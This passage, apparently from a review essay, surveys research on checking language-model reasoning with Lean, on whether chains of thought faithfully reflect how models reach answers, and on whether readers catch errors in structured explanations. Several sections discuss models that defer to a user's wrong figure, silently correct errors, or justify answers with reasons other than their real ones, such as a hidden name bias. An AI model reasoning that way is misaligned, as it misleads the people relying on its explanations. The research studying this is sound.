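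The gap therefore overstates how many mistranslations could be formally proved, but it is unclear by how much, because Zhang and colleagues did not try to prove the statements. They also found tautologies and statements with conditions that nothing can satisfy, and Lean would accept proofs of both.

### When the judge makes the mistakes

Newer models did much better. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 one attempt to translate each statement, without tools, and 94.3% and 96.0% of their translations compiled, respectively. GPT-5.2, the only judge in this test, accepted each model's translations for 83.3% of the statements, compared with 20.7% for its own single attempts.

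That left 54 rejections. Two newer models reviewed them and attributed only four to mistranslation. They attributed 32 to errors by the judge and 11 to textbook statements that were false, ambiguous or missing context. The other seven involved the judge, the statement or both. In one case, GPT-5.2 scored one model's translation 10 and the other model's almost identical translation 2.

A judge's rejections become less informative as translators improve. Let e be the share of compiled translations that are wrong, f the share of accurate ones that the judge rejects, and m the share of wrong ones that it accepts. The share of rejections that are real errors is

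e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f).

If f and m are both 10%, this share is 79% when the translator is wrong 30% of the time and 8% when it is wrong 1% of the time.

The count of four errors is probably too low. Claude Opus 5.5 did the first stage of the review, including for its own translations, and in an earlier test the same procedure missed about one in six human-confirmed errors. Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. Both models may also have seen the textbooks in training. But they would do as badly as the older agent only if a great many errors had gone undetected.

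### Mistakes by experts

People who write formal statements by hand also make mistakes. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months writing Lean statements of the main results of 50 papers from the Annals, a leading mathematics journal. They reviewed each statement in depth, then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol look for errors. The models found mistakes in the formalizations of 11 papers, and the researchers corrected all of these mistakes before publication. Most of the 50 statements were in the easiest of five categories, so the journal's remaining papers may be harder to formalize correctly.

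For seven other papers, the models found that the published theorem was false as written because it lacked an assumption. Most of these omissions were trivial. For example, one theorem gives an upper bound proportional to log ℓ for a quantity that is always positive. The bound is zero when ℓ = 1, so the theorem needs the assumption that ℓ is at least 2.

The usual wording of the extreme value theorem has the same flaw, because it omits the condition that the set must be nonempty. Version B is a literal translation of that wording, and version A is what mathematicians mean. A translator therefore has to work out what the author intended. Browning and colleagues sometimes had to ask the authors, because experts in some fields leave conventions unstated, such as which definition of the Fourier transform they use.

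Errors are also common in larger collections. Browning and colleagues report that FormalConjectures, a repository mainly of open problems, had 3,604 formal statements in October 2026 and had merged 511 corrections of misformalizations. That is about one correction for every seven statements, though some statements may have needed several. An open problem has no known proof, so a false formal version can go unnoticed for a long time.

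### A certificate that no kernel checked

Some mathematical proofs rely on ordinary programs instead of a proof assistant. Zheng (2026), in *Computer-assisted Proof Under Audit*, examined one published in *Communications in Mathematical Physics* in 2025, which is part of a larger argument about whether solutions to fluid equations can break down. The proof's certificate is a set of MATLAB programs that test inequalities using exact arithmetic. Zheng found 11 defects that affect the proof. One test used a limit that was five times too weak, and the programs left out two sums that the 2025 paper said they computed.

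In another case, the proof needed an upper limit for

e^(−t) × ∫ e^s W(s) ds, integrated from t to infinity,

but the program left out the factor e^s inside the integral. If W(s) = e^(−2s), for example, the correct value is e^(−2t), while the program gets ½e^(−3t). The program's value is smaller for every t ≥ 0, so it cannot serve as an upper limit. Zheng does not conclude that the theorem is false, only that the published certificate fails to prove it.

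Running the programs again would reproduce the same defects. Exact arithmetic eliminates rounding errors but does not show that a program calculates the quantity in the paper or that the result implies the theorem. In this proof, people had made those connections in prose, and the published version contained none of the corrections Zheng found necessary.

A Lean certificate contains a proof of the inequality itself. Lean's kernel would reject a proof that used ½e^(−3t) as an upper bound for e^(−2t) or left out a sum the inequality requires. The same mistakes could still enter through a bad definition or a final statement that differs from the paper's.

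### Checking the translation of each step

Checking a prose proof in Lean requires translating its steps as well as its conclusion. A translator that is good at mathematics may correct the proof while translating it. Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, tested this by changing a single number or symbol in a prose proof. For example, a proof that correctly goes from 2x + 3 = 17 to 2x = 14 might be changed to give 2x = 16 instead. An accurate translation would keep the 16, and Lean would reject the step.

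Most of the seven models tested put the original back. Among outputs where it was possible to tell, the five models not designed for translating proofs kept the change only 6.3% of the time on average. The two specialised systems, ProofBridge and ProofFlow, kept it 42% and 26% of the time. The prompts asked for Lean code that compiles, which may have encouraged repairs. Repairs are useful for proving the theorem, but they hide errors from someone checking the prose.

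*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks the translation of a step into Lean before relying on Lean's result. The system divides a prose proof into small inferences and selects the ones that look suspicious. The inferences have to be small because a prover may reach the conclusion of a larger one by a different route that avoids the mistake. If a proof goes from a to b and then from b to c, a formal proof that a implies c doesn't show that either step is valid.

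FaithSieve translates each selected inference into Lean, and a language model scores the translation:

score = √(P × C) × H.

P measures how well the translation preserves the premises, and C measures how well it preserves the conclusion. H is an overall score that covers things like the direction of an implication. If a translation keeps two of three premises and is otherwise perfect, its score is √(2/3), or about 0.82. The system revises translations that score too low, and ignores Lean's result if the score is still too low after revision.

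With GPT-5.4, FaithSieve correctly identified the first error, or the absence of one, in 81.4% of 350 olympiad-style proofs, compared with 72.3% when GPT-5.4 judged the prose directly. On 200 university-level proofs, the figures were 84.5% and 75.0%. With a looser translation check, FaithSieve's accuracy on the olympiad-style proofs fell to 70.9%, so without a strict check the formal evidence gave no advantage over judging the prose directly.

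FaithSieve's check is still unreliable. Two experts compared 135 of the Lean statements with the claims they were supposed to express and judged 20 inaccurate. FaithSieve had accepted 13 of those 20 and 105 of the 115 accurate ones, so about 89% of the statements it accepted were accurate, compared with 85% of the whole sample. Some of the improvement in finding errors may come from the revisions that a low score triggers.

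### Separating what is proved from what is trusted

Another response is to accept that some parts of an explanation will remain unproved, and to label them. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) uses Lean to verify the calculations around a language model without trying to verify that its answer is true. For example, a language model might judge whether each claim in an answer agrees with the retrieved documents. Lean can then prove that, given those judgements, the share of contradicted claims is below a set limit.

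Each certificate lists the assumptions it depends on in four groups: Lean's standard axioms, mathematical results that still lack a Lean proof, assumptions about cryptography, and judgements by models or people. A doctor could see that a certificate relies on a model's reading of a drug label and check the label, but listing an assumption does not make it more likely to be true. In a test with questions from HotpotQA, the system blocked every contradiction that Koomullil had inserted, but also 6.4% of the answers it should have let through. It cannot catch a false claim that agrees with a false document.

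In mathematics, the unproved part can be short enough for a person to read, as it is in the OpenAI manuscripts that have a Lean proof of the main theorem. But reading is not completely reliable either, as the mistakes in the *Annals* dataset show. In a sample made up mostly of the agent's rejected translations, each pair of Zhang and colleagues' reviewers agreed on only 70% to 75% of items. Lean later showed that the majority of reviewers had accepted at least three inaccurate translations.

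Readers can catch more errors by testing a statement on simple cases. Trying the extreme value theorem on the empty set exposes version B. Trying it on an interval without endpoints exposes version C, because the conclusion should fail there for some functions but in version C never does. Browning and colleagues' instructions to the models suggested similar tests. Such testing is manageable for one important theorem, but much less manageable for a long chain of thought in which every step has its own translation.

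### Premises about the world

Someone who has to prove a false mathematical premise is likely to get stuck. Version B, for example, would block any larger proof that depended on it, unless the proof's author added it as an axiom. A premise about minerals, medicine or tax law enters a formal argument as an assumption, so the argument can pass even if the premise is false. A false premise may even help it pass, as a convenient one generated by VeriCoT could. False premises are also common, as Weir and colleagues found when they rated model-written decompositions.

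Mathematicians can refute version B by thinking of the empty set. To refute the claim that quartz is a kind of prism, someone has to know about quartz or look it up. Facts can also change. Koomullil's example is the claim that a patient's kidney function is good enough for a certain drug. Whether the claim is true depends on a measurement, which may be inaccurate or out of date, and on the drug's current label.

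Everyday generalisations are also hard to formalise. If a translator turns "seeds are often found inside fruits" into a statement about all fruits, the statement is false, with strawberries as a counterexample. If the translator keeps "often", the premise is true but entails nothing about any particular fruit.

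## Does a valid proof show how the model reached its answer?

An explanation can have true premises, valid steps and an accurate translation, and still have played no part in producing the answer. Someone who gets 17 × 23 = 391 from a calculator may explain it as 17 × 20 plus 17 × 3, or 340 + 51. The explanation is correct, but checking its arithmetic would not show that the person used a calculator.

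### Two claims called "faithful"

Researchers use "faithful" to mean two things. It can mean that the answer follows from the explanation, which a reader can test from the text alone. It can also mean that the explanation reflects the process that produced the answer, which depends on what the model and any program around it did.

Tafjord and colleagues define a faithful explanation as one from which the answer follows, but they also use the word for an explanation that determined which answer was chosen. They call Entailer's trees faithful explanations of its choices because the program always picks the answer with the highest-scoring tree, and this does show that the trees determined the choice. It is less certain that the answers follow from the trees, since the model itself judges whether each step holds, and human raters thought the conclusion clearly followed in only a little over 70%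 of cases. Tafjord and colleagues also tried a version that could use the model's direct answer when that had higher confidence. In two tests, this version chose an answer other than the one with the highest-scoring tree for 16.8% and 14.2% of the questions, so they no longer called its trees faithful in every case.

In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lyu and colleagues (2023) have a model translate the question into a symbolic language, and a solver then works out the answer. The answer follows logically from the symbolic text, and the solver used that text to calculate it. However, this doesn't show how the model produced the translation.

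*Logic-LM* (2023) describes a similar system and guarantees faithful reasoning "as long as the problem formulation is correct". This condition matters for getting the right answer, but not for showing where the answer came from, because the solver calculates the answer from the model's formulas even when they are wrong.

Perrier describes a well-typed chain as a certificate of "computational faithfulness" and, as evidence, compares GPT-5's typed programs with its prose reasoning. Every operation in the program matched a line of prose in 43% of cases, and at least half of the operations did in another 38%. But GPT-5 wrote both texts, so their agreement is weak evidence of what happened inside the network. Perrier concedes that the chains in the experiments did not necessarily determine what the model did. The type checks therefore support the claim that the answer follows from the stated premises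 and operations, but they do not establish whether the model reached its answer that way.

### Where the answer comes from

Suppose a museum charges £12 a ticket, with £3 off for each child, and a user asks what two adults and three children pay. The correct total is 2 × 12 + 3 × 9 = £51. But the user adds, "I think it's £57", which leads the model to treat the discount as £3 off for the whole group and get 5 × 12 − 3 = £57.

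If the model answers first and writes a proof afterwards, the proof cannot have influenced the answer. It shows one way to get from a premise about the discount to £57. The model may have misread the discount, or copied the user's figure and then generated a calculation to fit it.

If the model writes only the formula and a program calculates the total, the model can't get £57 just by copying it. It has to write a formula that gives £57, and a reader can see that formula. But the formula doesn't show that the user's remark was the reason for it. *Logic-LM*'s last stage puts the solver's result back into ordinary language, and if a language model does this, it could in principle change the answer again.

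A tree search would build arguments for both £51 and £57 and pick the one with the higher score. The record can include the losing tree too, so it may show how close the decision was. But the scores still come from the network. In Entailer's design, the model's input can include the question and the proposed answer when it scores a premise, so a remark in the question could raise a false premise's score.

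| Arrangement | What the structure records | What stays inside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Proof written after the answer | One route to the answer | How the model reached the answer and why it wrote this proof |
| Solver that works from the model's translation | Every step from the formulas to the result | Why the model wrote those formulas |
| Tree search that selects the answer | The premises, their scores and the comparison between trees | Why the model proposed those premises and gave them those scores |

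### Another route to the same theorem

A formal proof may not even follow the prose proof it is supposed to represent. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (Mao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the theorem in Euclid's *Elements* that if a triangle ABC has equal angles at B and C, the sides AB and AC are also equal.

Euclid argues by contradiction. If the sides were unequal, one would be longer, say AB. He marks a point D on AB so that DB is as long as AC. Triangles DBC and ACB then match in two sides and the angle between them, so they are equal. But DBC is only part of ACB, so the two cannot be equal.

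A much shorter Lean proof reflects the triangle to swap B and C. The reflected copy fits the original exactly, so AB equals AC. Lean accepts both this proof and one that follows Euclid because it treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, a rule called proof irrelevance. If Euclid's argument had contained a mistake, the short proof would still have passed, and a reader might have taken that as support for his argument.

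Mao and colleagues built a system, Pistis, that keeps the formal proof close to the prose. It divides the prose into segments that each make one assertion, translates each assertion, and has language models prove the translations one by one. The result must meet five conditions:

- The segments must cover the whole prose proof.
- Each segment must make a single assertion.
- The translation of each assertion and assumption must be accurate.
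- The formal assertions must appear in the same order as in the prose.
- Any theorem that the prose cites must appear in the formal proof before the step that relies on it.

Human experts check the second and third conditions, and scripts check the others. On the first three books of the *Elements*, the system found at least 52 gaps, including two wrong citations in the translated text. Mao and colleagues call the conditions necessary but not sufficient, because they don't capture everything the author had in mind.

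They also call this match "faithfulness", but it is a match between two texts. If a model wrote the prose, Pistis could show that the written argument works, but not that the model used it to reach its answer.

### Silent corrections and hidden shortcuts

A proof checker tests part of what Barez and colleagues call soundness, the one criterion for a faithful chain that they treat as optional.

One failure they describe is silent error correction. In their example, a model wrongly calculates the longest side of a right-angled triangle as 16, then finds the perimeter by adding "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other two sides, 5 and 12. Using 16 would have given 33, but the model gets the correct answer of 30. It must have obtained the 13 in a way that the text does not show.

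A checker that compared the two lines would find this mistake, so structure helps here. But it may not help if a model translates the chain into a formal language and writes 13 in both places, as many of the translators that Gui and colleagues tested probably would. The formal proof would then pass, and a reader who saw only that proof would have no evidence that the original reasoning was different.

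A valid explanation can differ from the calculation that produced the answer. In research on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the sum with features that work like a lookup table. When asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught at school, in which one adds 6 and 9, writes 5, carries 1, and gets 95. Every step of that method is valid, so a checker would find no error. Researchers discovered the difference only by tracing the calculation inside the network.

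### Does splitting a question into parts help?

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), most of them researchers at Anthropic, point out in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* that Lyu and colleagues relied on the design of their system to make it faithful and did not explicitly measure its faithfulness. Radhakrishnan and Nguyen's team did measure faithfulness, in the closest there is to a direct comparison between free-text and structured reasoning. They tested a model from the Claude 1.3 generation on 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four sets.

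The model reasoned in three ways. In the first, it wrote an ordinary chain of thought. In the second, it wrote subquestions and answered each one in the same text. For example, to decide whether The Shins formed before Paramore, it wrote a subquestion about when each band formed and answered 1996 and 2004. In the third, called factored decomposition, the model wrote the subquestions, answered each in a separate conversation that did not include the original question, and then used the collected answers to choose an option.

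The researchers adapted two tests from Lanham and colleagues. In one, they cut the reasoning short, and in the other, they planted a mistake in one step. In a third test, the user suggested a wrong answer. The model never mentioned this suggestion in the responses the researchers read, so a drop in accuracy would suggest unfaithful reasoning.

| Measure | Chain of thought | Subquestions in the same text | Subquestions in separate conversations |
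|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Fall in accuracy after a wrong suggestion (percentage points) | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

The middle column isolates the effect of the format, since the model still had the whole question in its context. Compared with free text, planted mistakes changed three times as many answers, but the wrong suggestion did more harm. Separate conversations reduced that harm, probably because a subquestion about when Paramore formed doesn't reveal which answer the user prefers. The benefit seems to come more from hiding the suggestion than from the layout. Some influence remained, since the suggestion was still in context when the model wrote the subquestions and chose the final answer.

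Cutting the reasoning short produced similar results. The model needed more of its reasoning to reach the same answer when it answered subquestions in separate conversations, but the subquestion format alone made little difference. In another test, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was option A, which had little effect on any of the three methods. Radhakrishnan and colleagues rank subquestions in the same text above ordinary chains of thought by averaging their measures, so the ranking depends on how much weight each test gets.

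The planted mistakes are also hard to interpret. A model that notices a mistake and openly corrects it has reasoned faithfully, even though its answer stays the same. Such corrections may be easier in free text than in a strict series of questions and answers, in which case free text would look less faithful than it is. Barez and colleagues add that an edited chain may be unlike anything the model would write itself, and that the model may behave unpredictably for that reason alone.

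*The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) raises another doubt. It found that a model with 3 billion parameters, given worked solutions to school mathematics problems, mostly copied the answer from the last line. Altering the last third of the solutions lowered the model's accuracy by 76 percentage points when they ended with a line stating the answer. The same kind of alteration lowered accuracy by only 4 points when that line was removed and the reasoning was left in place.

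Garcia also gave models correct reasoning followed by a wrong final answer. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters repeated the wrong answer in 63% to 100% of cases, while a 14-billion-parameter model did so in 30% and a 32-billion-parameter model in about 1%. The effect may therefore be small in large models, and it applies to chains with an explicit answer line. But it could also explain some of the changed answers in the 2023 study, because a planted mistake can alter the conclusion that the model writes and then reads. There seems to be no replication of that study with a newer model.

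### What the hidden states reveal

Researchers can also look inside the network while the model writes. Its hidden states are the lists of numbers that each layer calculates for each token. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a probe, a simple formula that uses these numbers to estimate the probability that a chain will end in a wrong answer:

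p(error) = σ(w · h + b).

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The probe was trained on a model's solutions to 100 mathematics problems.

The usual score for such a probe is the AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen wrong chain a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and the probe scored about 0.95 for a model with 3 billion parameters. The scores for five models on new problems ranged from 0.72 to 0.96, and a smaller analysis of the 3-billion-parameter model gave only 0.80. The model's stated confidence was much less informative, averaging 4.87 out of 5 for right chains and 4.55 for wrong ones.

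After only the first step of a chain, the probe scored 0.79, while a program given only the words of that step scored 0.59. Yuan and colleagues go too far in concluding that the model conceals what it knows about its errors, because the program only counted words, and a careful reader might have noticed more. The hidden state also contains information about the question, which the program was not given, so the probe may partly have been detecting hard problems. To test this, the researchers compared right and wrong attempts at the same problem. Wrong attempts got higher error scores on average, though the gap was tiny in one of the four models.

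They then tried to use the signal to improve the answers:

- They adjusted the hidden states to remove the error signal while the model wrote. Accuracy rose by at most four percentage points, and the strongest adjustment lowered it by six in the smaller of two models.
- They chose the attempt with the lowest error score out of 12. The smaller model then got 62% of problems right, compared with 75% for the most common answer, although 88% of the problems had at least one right attempt.
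- They asked the model to try again, which lowered accuracy by three points. Doing so only when the answer was known to be wrong raised it by one.
- They mixed in hidden states from a correct chain. An equal mixture reduced the smaller model's accuracy from 65% to zero, because its text stopped making sense.

For this reason, they call the signal diagnostic rather than causal, like a thermometer that can show a fever but can't cure it. The evidence that the signal isn't causal is weaker than the evidence that it is diagnostic. Using the signal to choose among finished attempts or to request a new one tests whether it is useful, not whether it affects the answer. Mixing hidden states may have been too crude to reveal an effect. In the same experiment, subtracting the error signal raised the larger model's accuracy from 33% to 47%, but these percentages fit a test of only about 15 problems,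 so the gain could easily be chance.

Yuan and colleagues label 65% of the wrong chains unfaithful because the model stated high confidence while the probe gave a high error score. But if the signal the probe detected had no effect on the answer, it was not one of the critical causes that Barez and colleagues want a chain to include. Leaving it out would make the stated confidence unreliable without making the reasoning unfaithful.

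### When a correct argument is enough

Defenders of proofs can reply that people usually want to know whether an answer is right, and that a correct argument shows this however the model found it. This reply is convincing in mathematics. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be just as good if the model had found it by luck, and mathematicians do not require a proof to describe how its author thought of it.

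Barez and colleagues consider a medical version of the reply. A model may diagnose a patient by matching them to similar cases in its training data, and then justify the diagnosis with textbook knowledge. Doctors can still use the explanation to understand and verify the diagnosis. Barez and colleagues object that such explanations may lead doctors to trust the model too much and may hide systematic errors.

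This objection is more serious when the premises support the conclusion without entailing it. A ring-shaped rash and a new kitten, for example, only make ringworm likely. A doctor who accepts that diagnosis is relying partly on the model's judgement that the evidence is sufficient, and therefore on how the model formed that judgement. If the premises entailed the diagnosis, the doctor would only need to confirm the premises.

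The reply also fails when people use an explanation to predict what a model will do next. A model that matches cases may do well in the hospital where its training data came from and badly in one with different patients. People couldn't foresee this from its textbook explanations, because the textbook applies equally well in both places. A developer who wants to repair the model also needs to know that it matches cases.

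Researchers often assume, without testing it, that a chain of thought shows how the model reached its answer. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers about chains of thought from 2024 and 2025. In 217 of them, the main method or a safety argument relied on the chain as an account of the model's internal computation. Among papers on medical AI, 14 of 35 did so.

Barez and colleagues give three arguments for requiring a model's stated reasons to be its real ones, even though people's are not always. They argue that a person's reasons in important matters can be checked against documents, that training can teach models to hide their aims, and that researchers may inspect a network in ways that would be unacceptable with a person. The first argument is weak, because a model's premises can also be checked against documents. The other two are better grounds for holding models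 to a higher standard than people.

That standard matters most when good arguments support different choices. Suppose a model recommends one of two job applicants, and one has more experience while the other has better references. The model could truthfully cite whichever fact supports its choice, even if the choice was based on the applicant's name. Checking the premises would reveal no error in either case. To discover the bias, someone would have to swap the names on many pairs of applications and see whether the recommendations changed.

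## Do people catch more errors in structured explanations?

Readers of a structured explanation may rate it more highly, predict the system's output more accurately or find more errors. Each of these can happen without the others, and only finding more errors makes hidden errors rarer. For example, someone might like Entailer's quartz tree for its clarity, and predict from it that the system will say quartz can split light, without noticing that quartz is not a kind of prism.

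Researchers often judge a method of structuring reasoning by whether it makes the model more accurate, but accuracy is little evidence of how the method affects readers. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) sorts 25 such methods by the form in which users see the reasoning, such as a chain, tree or graph, and evaluates six of these forms from the reader's perspective.

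### What people prefer

Tafjord and colleagues compared Entailer's explanations with those of Macaw, an earlier question-answering system by two of the same researchers. Six annotators from the researchers' institute rated 100 pairs of explanations, without knowing that each pair came from two different systems. They thought the conclusion clearly followed from the premises in over 70% of Entailer's explanations, compared with 34% of Macaw's. They preferred Entailer's explanation in 57% of pairs and Macaw's in 23%.

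The annotators also rated about 90% of Entailer's premises correct and only one incorrect. They were unsure about the rest, which were mostly vague statements such as "Claws are used for cracking open shells". Every explanation supported a correct answer, so the annotators had few errors to find.

The comparison does not show that the tree format caused the preference. Entailer had already discarded premises and steps that its own model rejected, while Macaw's explanations had not been filtered this way. The trees were also only one step deep. Comparing Entailer's trees with the same sentences written as a paragraph would have tested the format better. The RLHF experiment by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues also suggests that people can prefer explanations that mislead them.

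### Predicting the system's verdict

*ProoFVer* (Krishna, Riedel and Vlachos, 2021) describes a system that checks claims against sentences from Wikipedia. The system writes a proof by replacing parts of the claim with matching parts of the evidence and labelling each replacement. For example, if a claim calls a book a short story and the evidence calls it a novel, the label records a contradiction. A simple program then uses the sequence of labels to decide whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient.

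Fifteen PhD students, postdocs and industry researchers tried to predict the system's verdicts. For half of the items, they saw the proof, with the labels in plain English, and the sentences it used. For the other half, they saw no proof but all five sentences that the system had retrieved. They predicted 81.7% of verdicts correctly with the proof and 69.4% without it, but the benefit depended on the verdict:

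| System's verdict | Correct predictions with the proof | Correct predictions with the evidence only |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 91.7% | 73.3% |
| Refuted | 86.7% | 70.0% |
| Not enough information | 66.7% | 65.0% |

The difference in the last row is one prediction out of 60. Krishna and colleagues found that people often filled gaps in the evidence with their own knowledge, and so expected a definite verdict. A reader who fills a gap in an argument the same way may accept an invalid step.

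The proofs had two advantages besides their structure. Readers had fewer sentences to read, and some of the labels, such as "Evidence span contradicts the claim span", almost gave away the verdict.

Someone can also predict a system's verdict correctly without noticing that the verdict is wrong. One claim was that the song "Hot Right Now" is mistakenly attributed to DJ Fresh, but according to the evidence, the song is by DJ Fresh. The system's proof did not account for the word "mistakenly", so the system concluded that the evidence supported the claim. A reader who trusted this proof would predict that verdict correctly but miss the error.

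### Finding planted errors

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, directly tested whether readers find errors in explanations of school-level word problems. Each explanation had four to seven steps. One problem is to find the area in square feet of a bathroom that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 tiles long. The room is 5 feet by 10 feet, so the answer is 50 square feet. An explanation with a unit error might convert the 60-inch width to 6 feet and give an area of 60 square feet.

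The same reasoning appeared in four formats:

- Plain text gave the problem, the steps in paragraphs and the answer.
- Interactive text showed one step at a time, with buttons to move forwards and backwards.
- Pseudo-code gave each step as a line of simple program code.
- The interactive graph showed each quantity as a node and each operation as a link between nodes, with some text underneath.

The three interactive formats also showed a summary of the problem beside the explanation and kept each quantity in the same colour wherever it appeared.

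The researchers recruited 129 undergraduates and excluded four who answered unusually quickly or slowly. Each student saw ten explanations in a single format. One explanation was correct, and the other nine each contained a different type of planted error. The students had to judge whether each explanation was correct and, if not, identify the wrong step.

| Format | Correct judgements | Wrong step identified | Average time per explanation |
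|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Students were significantly more accurate with each interactive format than with plain text, on both measures of accuracy. They misjudged 14.4% of explanations with the graph and 26.5% with plain text. No two formats differed significantly in the time students took.

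The first column of results is hard to interpret because nine out of ten explanations were wrong. A student who called every explanation incorrect would have scored 90%, more than any of the four groups. A format could therefore raise the score just by making readers more suspicious. The second column is better evidence because readers can't identify the wrong step through suspicion alone.

Each group saw only about 31 correct explanations in total, too few to estimate precisely how often a format led students to reject sound reasoning. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance between correct and incorrect explanations, but say that equal numbers would have required 18 questions per student, and they wanted to avoid tiring people.

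### Was it the graph?

The experiment does not isolate the effect of the graph. The rate of correct judgements was 7.1 percentage points higher with interactive text than with plain text, and 12.1 points higher with the graph, so more than half of the graph's advantage was present with interactive text alone. For identifying the wrong step, the gains over plain text were 13.2 points with interactive text and 19.1 points with the graph. The interactive formats did not differ significantly from one another in correct judgements.

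The colours, the summary or the division into steps could each have produced much of the improvement. Dividing a text into steps is a kind of structure, so the result is some evidence that structure helps. But it does not show that readers need to see which premises support which conclusion.

A fairer test of a graph would give both groups the same words. *Graphionale* (2026) describes such an experiment, comparing graphs with text that contains the same information, organised with headings and bullet points. The tasks include verbal and visual reasoning because a graph may be more useful for one than the other.

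Zhou and colleagues also make a mistake in reporting their statistics. They give the same result, H(3) = 13.12 and p = 0.004, for correct judgements, wrong steps and time, using a Kruskal–Wallis test, which checks whether at least one of several groups differs from the others. Three different sets of measurements are very unlikely to produce identical results, so at least two of these are probably copying errors. The result for time is especially doubtful because the group averages differ by less than seven seconds, while the standard deviation within each group is around 40 seconds. The paper reports separate figures for the comparisons between pairs of formats, so the main finding may still be right, but it needs replication.

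The researchers also compared the formats on each of the nine error types and found no significant differences. They suggest that the benefit is general, because the interactive formats did numerically better on most types. But each student saw only one error of each type, so these comparisons were too small to show whether the benefit is general or limited to a few types.

The problems were easy enough for the undergraduates to solve independently and compare answers. In that sense, the students were close to experts, yet those who read plain text often failed to identify the wrong step. A doctor or lawyer checking a difficult case may not have their own answer to compare. Structure could help them more because they depend more on the explanation, or less because the premises are the hard part to judge. The experiment cannot show which is true.

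The students' preferences did not always match their performance. They rated the graph highest for overall satisfaction and pseudo-code highest for engagement, but interactive text was the most popular format for studying mathematics.

### Which errors readers miss

*Critical or Compliant?* helps show which errors readers miss in ordinary prose. In its experiment, 800 crowdworkers each read one explanation of whether the behaviour in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable. The researchers left some explanations intact and altered others by leaving something out, adding a contradiction or inventing content. They then asked each crowdworker whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

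Readers flagged 69.0% of the explanations with contradictions and 66.3% of those with invented content, but only 39.4% of those with omissions. They also flagged 15.5% of the intact explanations, so some of the correct flags may have been lucky guesses. Contradictions and invented content are visible in the text, but to catch an omission, a reader has to notice that a premise is missing.

Some readers may not have flagged the missing premise because they thought it was too obvious to state. It is often reasonable to leave out obvious premises in everyday argument, so a reader who doesn't flag one hasn't always made a serious mistake.

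Readers who missed an error gave the system an average trust rating of 3.12 out of 7, close to the 3.23 for intact explanations. Those who noticed an error gave it 1.99. This difference does not prove that noticing the error lowered their trust, because people who already distrusted the system may have looked harder for errors.

A confident tone made readers less likely to report an error. The researchers added words such as "definitely" to some explanations and "might" to others. Readers flagged 50.4% of the hedged explanations, 47.0% of the unaltered ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. Agreement with the verdict and trust in the system hardly changed.

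These percentages seem to include the intact explanations, since the average for the flawed ones alone would be about 58%, so part of the fall may come from fewer false alarms. However, tone had the strongest effect on omissions, which were already the hardest errors to notice.

The result could also matter for structured explanations, although the experiment did not include trees. If a tree turns "this might be ringworm" into "this is ringworm", it may sound more confident than the original prose and make readers less careful.

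In principle, proof trees should help readers most with omissions, since a tree is supposed to state every premise. Zhou and colleagues included missing steps among the nine types of error they tested, but too few people read each format to show whether it helped readers catch them.

Telling readers what to look for may be a simpler remedy. In a related test, language models found 31% of omissions when asked a general question about errors, but 79% when the prompt described the possible types of error, with no increase in false alarms. A prompt aimed at omissions raised the figure to 90%, but the models then wrongly flagged half of the intact explanations. The researchers did not test whether similar instructions help people.

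### Tools that flag suspicious steps

Long chains of thought are harder to check than the short explanations in these experiments. *When the Chain Breaks* describes ReasonDiag, a tool that flags steps that may be wrong and draws links from each step to the steps that depend on it. Sixteen people with backgrounds in subjects such as finance, engineering and mathematics used it to examine two chains of thought.

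One chain had 97 steps and ended in a wrong answer to an arithmetic problem. A mathematics student followed the links back from the answer and found that the model had borrowed from the thousands digit in a subtraction without reducing that digit. On average, participants rated the tool 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps.

These ratings are encouraging, but the researchers did not compare the participants with a group that read the same chains as plain text. The interviews therefore cannot show how many more errors people find with the tool, if any.

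The participants also had to deal with false alarms. In a separate test on 13 chains, ReasonDiag's error detector found 80% of the wrong steps on average, but only 31% of the steps it flagged were wrong. GPT-5 with a simple prompt found 66% of the wrong steps, and 43% of the steps it flagged were wrong. The researchers chose to accept more false alarms because a user can dismiss one by checking a single step, while a user looking for a missed error may have to search the whole chain.

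But checking a flagged step can be difficult. Participants quickly understood factual errors when the tool showed evidence against the claim. Subtle logical errors took longer because they still had to reconstruct the argument and compare it with the question. One participant also said that when many of the lines linking steps crossed, it was impossible to tell which steps were connected. A diagram that makes a three-step argument clear may therefore be much less useful for an argument with a hundred steps.

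### Checking proofs with Lean in the background

*LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets students write mathematical proofs in ordinary language and check them with Lean. The system divides a proof into small steps, translates each into Lean and tries to prove it. It then translates each formal statement back into ordinary language, shows it beside the student's original, and marks the step green if Lean has accepted it.

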